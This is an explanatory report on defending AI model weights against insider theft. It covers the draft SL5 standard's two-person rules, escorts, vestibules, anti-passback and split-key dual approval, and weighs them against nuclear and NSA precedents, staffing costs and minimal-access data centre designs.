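AI companies have been fairly open about the limits of their defences against insiders. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it committed in its policy to strong controls against "basic" insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. It defined a basic insider as someone without even temporary access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic therefore did not claim that the standard would stop the people best placed to steal the weights. These exclusions are consistent with RAND's view that defending against state-run insiders belongs to the upper security levels.

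In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score for this promise was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public sign of the safeguards. Some companies may have had good safeguards but kept them private, since describing a defence in detail can help an attacker, but the public has little reason to trust a promise that outsiders can't check.

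OpenAI had by then started to tighten security at its offices. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced fingerprint checks for certain rooms, kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, and blocked outgoing internet connections that lacked specific approval. Staff working on one secret model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who were also on the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments of this kind. Their value depends on covering the right places, and fourteen months later the executive conference room was evidently not well enough protected, whether or not it had a fingerprint check.

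The most visible change since then is that companies have begun to recruit counterintelligence staff, who detect and stop spying. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs.

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
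| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Most of the salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. The figures are evidence of concern and spending, but they don't show whether the new staff have caught anyone. Some of the growth may also reflect the companies' expansion. The hiring began before the OpenAI arrest, so that case can't be the only reason for it.

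These recruits will have the same statistical problem as the imaginary company with 504 suspicious employees. Former intelligence officers may be better than a personnel department at distinguishing a foreign service's approach from an ordinary friendship. But they no longer have their old agencies' files, so companies would still depend on government warnings, as they do in vetting.

Senior people may be the hardest to watch. Ma quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says that approaches by spies often begin with a business introduction, drinks or a dating app, and that by the time a security officer objects, the executive may be unwilling to listen. O'Neill advises companies to teach executives to recognise manipulation and to give other people a way to intervene. An employee two levels down can hardly suspend the chief executive's badge, so the board would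 need the power to do it.

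## Two-person rules, escorts and vestibules

Employers cannot reliably tell which of their staff will turn dishonest, so some controls are designed as if one of them already has. They require a second person to be in the room or to approve a sensitive action before it can go ahead. Several also limit what someone can do with a stale or borrowed badge. Most are old ideas from nuclear plants and the armed forces, and the draft SL5 standard combines them for AI facilities.

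### An entry under the SL5 draft

Suppose the technician who repairs cooling pumps works for an outside supplier and has to replace a valve inside a Red Zone, the hardened enclosure that holds protected systems. Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, her visit would go roughly like this:

1. She passes the outer layers, such as the site fence and the building's ordinary doors. She leaves her phone behind, because the draft permits no wireless devices in a Red Zone.
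2. An escort meets her. Only staff at SenL-5, the highest of the five sensitivity levels, may enter unescorted or escort others. An employee at SenL-4 would need an escort just as she does.
3. They enter through an access vestibule with interlocking doors. Each person authenticates with several factors, such as a card and a fingerprint, and sensors detect anyone who tries to follow.
4. Inside, the escort stays with her until she leaves, and staff log everything she does. Two authorised people must be present at all times.
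5. They leave through a vestibule, which the draft requires at exits as well as entrances.

It is unclear whether the technician and her escort count as the two people in step 4. She is not authorised, so on a strict reading two SenL-5 employees must watch her change the valve. On a looser reading, one employee could be alone with a visitor who does not know what that employee is allowed to do. The strict reading is safer but roughly doubles the cost.

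Door software can enforce part of the two-person rule. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a set of US military design criteria since replaced by the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02* (2025), describes how. When the area is empty, the door does not open for anyone who arrives alone. Once two people have badged in, others can come and go alone as long as two remain, and the last two must leave together. If a vestibule admits only one person at a time, the first of a pair would briefly be alone in the area. The designer could let a pair share the vestibule when the area is empty.

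### Which failures each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vestibule with sensors | A stranger who follows an employee through the door | Anyone whose own credentials work |
| Several authentication factors | Someone with a lost or borrowed badge | A former employee whose card, PIN and biometric template all remain active |
| Anti-passback | A second entry on the badge of someone already inside | A badge lent while its owner is elsewhere |
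| Two people present | One insider acting unseen | Two insiders who cooperate, or one whose partner doesn't understand the work |
| Continuous escort | A visitor who wanders off or touches the wrong equipment | A dishonest escort, or harm done through a computer |
| Dual approval | One administrator copying or deleting the weights alone | An approver who agrees without checking |

Anti-passback means the system refuses entry to a badge that has entered but not left. Without it, an employee could go in and pass the badge back to a friend outside. NPSA recommends combining it with measures against following, because anti-passback prevents two entries in a row on one badge but doesn't prevent two people from using a single entry, which a vestibule does. A weaker version blocks the badge only for a set time, such as half an hour. According to *UFC 4-021-02NF*, anti-passback is a standard feature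 of commercial systems but is typically switched off.

Anti-passback would not have stopped the alleged scan of Linwei Ding's badge at Google, because Ding was in China and the system would have had no record of him inside. It does help against copied badges. If the real owner is already inside, the system rejects the copy. If the copy is used first, the system rejects the owner's badge, and the owner will probably report the problem.

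The system needs an accurate record of who is inside, and the record becomes wrong when people leave without badging out. After a fire evacuation or a network failure, staff must reset the records before everyone can badge back in. NPSA advises sites to plan for this reset. A careless reset could mark someone who stayed behind as having left.

The controls also depend on one another. If the door checked only badges, an insider could present a colleague's badge along with their own and satisfy the two-person rule while alone. A biometric check and a vestibule that detects how many people are inside would prevent this.

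The two-person rule makes a stale credential harder to use, even if every machine still accepts it, because the former employee has to enter with a current employee, who may know that the person has left. A chance witness exposed the former employee who walked into the Energy Department's headquarters. The two-person rule requires a witness at every entry, although in a large company the witness may not have heard about the departure.

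### Dual approval for the weights

An insider may be able to copy weights without entering the hall, so the SL5 draft also calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify this partly by the limits of private vetting, since a company that can't be sure about any one person shouldn't let anyone act alone.

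The draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. The software can wait for a second approval, but an administrator who can edit the workflow may be able to remove that step. Alternatively, the key can be split so that nobody holds all of it.

Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 5. The operator picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. One custodian gets the point (1, 8), another gets (2, 11) and a third gets (3, 14). Any two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 5, the key. Many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian cannot work out the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, which ensures that one point reveals nothing about the key. Because any two custodians are enough, the company can still unlock its model if the third is ill.

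Splitting the key protects it only until two custodians combine their parts. If they do this on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the complete key.

Dual approval could have prevented much of the damage at Opexus, where Muneeb Akhter allegedly deleted government databases after his dismissal. His account still worked, but it would have been far less dangerous if each deletion had needed approval from someone outside his team. A system that accepted approval from any second employee might have accepted it from his twin brother, who also worked there, while the brother's account was still active.

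### The arithmetic of pairs

Suppose that each authorised person has a chance *p* of being compromised, meaning willing or forced to help a thief. If *N* people are on the access list and these chances are independent:

**chance of at least one compromised person = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

**chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* − *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)**

The table uses a *p* of 1%, which is only an illustration because nobody knows the true figure.

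| People on the list | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Cutting the access list from 100 people to 20 makes it about three and a half times less likely to include a compromised person, but nearly 16 times less likely to include two. Shortening the list therefore improves security more under a two-person rule than with a lock that one person can open alone. This supports the experts in RAND's 2024 study who wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

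If each person has a 1% chance of being compromised and a computer picks two at random, the chance that both are compromised on a given visit is one in 10,000. If the computer picks a new pair every day for a year, the chance that at least one pair is wholly compromised is about 3% with 100 people on the list and 1.5% with 20. Even then, the two might not know about each other, since an intelligence service has good reason to keep its agents apart.

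If insiders can choose their partners, they can defeat a two-person rule whenever at least two people on the list are compromised. With 100 people on the list, the chance of that is 26%, more than 2,000 times the chance that both people in one random pair are compromised. Drawing up the rota is therefore a sensitive job, and shift swaps should need approval from someone outside the pair.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that people are compromised independently. A spy service that has recruited one employee can ask that person which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. A compromised manager can hire an accomplice, and a compromised contractor can send a whole crew of them. Suppose the 100 people were 50 couples, and recruiters won over either both members of a couple or neither. Each person would still have a 1% chance of being compromised, but the chance of at least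 two compromised people on the list would rise from 26% to 39%, because anyone compromised would have a compromised partner.

Random pairing is also less secure when one person's compromise makes a colleague's more likely. If 1% of staff are compromised independently of one another, the chance that both members of a pair are compromised is one in 10,000. If a compromised person's partner has a 20% chance of also being compromised, it rises to one in 500. Sensible pairings therefore separate relatives, close friends and people who share a former employer or recruiter.

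### How the rule has worked in practice

The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017) concludes that insiders committed or assisted nearly all the nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known. In 2014 someone drained the turbine's lubricant at Doel-4, a Belgian reactor, shutting it for months and causing hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. Three years later, investigators still had not identified the culprit. A second person in the room might have prevented the sabotage, or at least been able to name a suspect.

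Under the two-person rule in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, both people need a clear view of each other and of the material, enough technical training to recognise an incorrect procedure, and a safe way to report it in time. Two people at opposite ends of a computer hall, with rows of racks between them, would not meet these conditions, and neither would an engineer paired with a guard who doesn't know which cable should go where.

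Escorts often have less expertise than the people in a two-person rule. Older guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says an escort need not have the technical knowledge that the "two man concept" requires. The IAEA expects more of escorts, who should know which areas and systems a visitor may reach and what work the visitor may do. It also warns that escorting doesn't protect computer systems well enough. An escort may watch a supplier's engineer connect a laptop for a routine update without being able to see what the laptop does.

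The two-person rule's effect on theft is hard to measure, because a theft that someone decided against leaves no trace. The United States has applied such a rule to nuclear weapons for decades, and there is no known case of an insider setting one off alone. That record is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the weapons also have coded locks and armed guards.

The evidence that the rule weakens over time is more concrete. The IAEA warns that the rule works only while the two people avoid complacency, which long friendship can cause, and advises managers to rotate them. In October 2013 the Associated Press reported that the US Air Force had punished missile-launch officers for leaving their underground post's blast door open while one member of the two-person crew slept. One officer was allowed to sleep during the 24-hour shift only if the door was shut. Both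 officers were present, as the two-person rule required, but neither enforced the requirement to keep the door shut.

Regulators have also relaxed controls on insiders. In 1996 the NRC's *Reconsideration of Nuclear Power Plant Security Requirements Associated with an Internal Threat* allowed plants to leave doors to vital areas unlocked if they kept the locks and alarms. Plants could also stop responding to some door alarms as security events.

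The closest precedent for an AI data centre comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, a contractor with a systems administrator's access, copied classified files in 2013, and the agency then set out to require two people for entry to its data centres and machine rooms. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that Defense Department auditors found the agency had only partly done so and did not consistently secure its server racks. The agency had cut the number of systems administrators but had not done enough to reduce privileged users. Naked Security's *NSA hasn’t closed security windows Snowden climbed through* (2018) reports that a later audit again found the agency had not properly applied two-person controls at data centres and equipment rooms.

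The NSA had difficulty making the two-person rule work, though few organisations have had a stronger reason to do so or more money to spend on it. This suggests that an AI company could announce the rule long before it applied at every door. Outside auditors exposed this gap between policy and practice at the NSA, but under the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance.

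### What the controls cost

A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed day and night needs about five full-time people, allowing for holidays, sickness and training. Two posts need about ten, all at SenL-5. If a company has three Red Zones that each need a pair around the clock, the list grows to 30 people. If each person has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that the list includes at least two compromised people rises from 0.4% to 3.6%. A zone that can stay empty and alarmed most of the time avoids much of this staffing and risk.

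Research offices with terminals on the protected network are also Red Zones, and they may be harder to staff than data halls. A company with 100 researchers at such terminals would have to vet nearly all of them to the highest level or seat an escort beside each small group. The draft keeps the weights in separate enclaves within the network, so entering the office does not automatically give a researcher direct access to them. But the researcher can still see and hear the research secrets in the room.

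Hardware faults are frequent in large clusters. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or about six faults a day. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 a day. If each fault needed an hour's visit from an outside technician with two SenL-5 escorts, the escorts would spend a combined 74 hours a day watching repairs, or more than nine eight-hour shifts.

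Many faults need no visit, because software can restart a machine or work around it. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days. An operator can also leave broken servers switched off and repair them all on one day a week. With 37 failures a day, each waiting three and a half days on average, about 130 servers would be idle at any time. If each held eight accelerators, the operator would lose about 1% of its computing power. That loss may be cheaper than escorting someone in every hour.

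In an emergency, safety has to come before the two-person rule. The last person inside must be able to leave a burning room alone, and someone whose partner collapses must be able to fetch help. Safety also has to come before dual approval when waiting for a second approver could endanger people. But an insider can exploit these exceptions. The IAEA warns that an insider might create an emergency to disguise a theft, and advises planners to assume that someone on the response team could be an adversary. It also recommends checking people as they evacuate. At a data centre, guards at the assembly point could search evacuees for drives without delaying anyone's escape.

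Escorting may be hardest during construction. If a site has 500 builders and each escort can watch five of them, it needs 100 escorts. If all 100 had to be at SenL-5, the access list would again have a 26% chance of including two compromised people.

It is better to finish and inspect a hall before any protected information enters it. But inspection has limits. In 1985 US officials stopped work on a new embassy building in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in its structure. AI companies also tend to open data centres in stages, so builders may work next to a live hall for years. The operator then needs a solid boundary between the construction area and the live hall, with separate entrances and no shared ducts large enough for a person.

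### Needing fewer people inside

Another approach is to design a facility that people rarely need to enter. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference (running a trained model). The design includes only the features the facility needs and divides the system into strictly separate parts. It uses data diodes, which pass information in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave as specified.

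In a related talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) explain the reasoning behind this kind of design. They describe listing every step in the data centre's work, cutting the unnecessary ones and constraining the rest. The constraints they chose were fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. If nobody can change the software, developers have no reason to visit, and if few parts come in, fewer people have to handle deliveries. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. If they are right, adding vestibules and escorts to an ordinary AI hall will achieve less than removing the reasons for people to enter.

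RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young chose a service that can run intermittently and with delays, but few commercial customers would accept that from a chatbot. Although RAND says companies could build such facilities now with proven technology, it calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the staff savings are still a prediction.

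In a very small team, rotating partners under the two-person rule also does little to prevent the familiarity that the IAEA warns about. Ten people can form only 45 pairs, so everyone will soon have worked with everyone else many times. The operator could occasionally bring in an outside observer, but that would add a name to the list.

Securing an inference centre does not protect the site where the company trains the model. The weights exist there first, on machines that engineers need to repair and that run software which researchers want to change every day.
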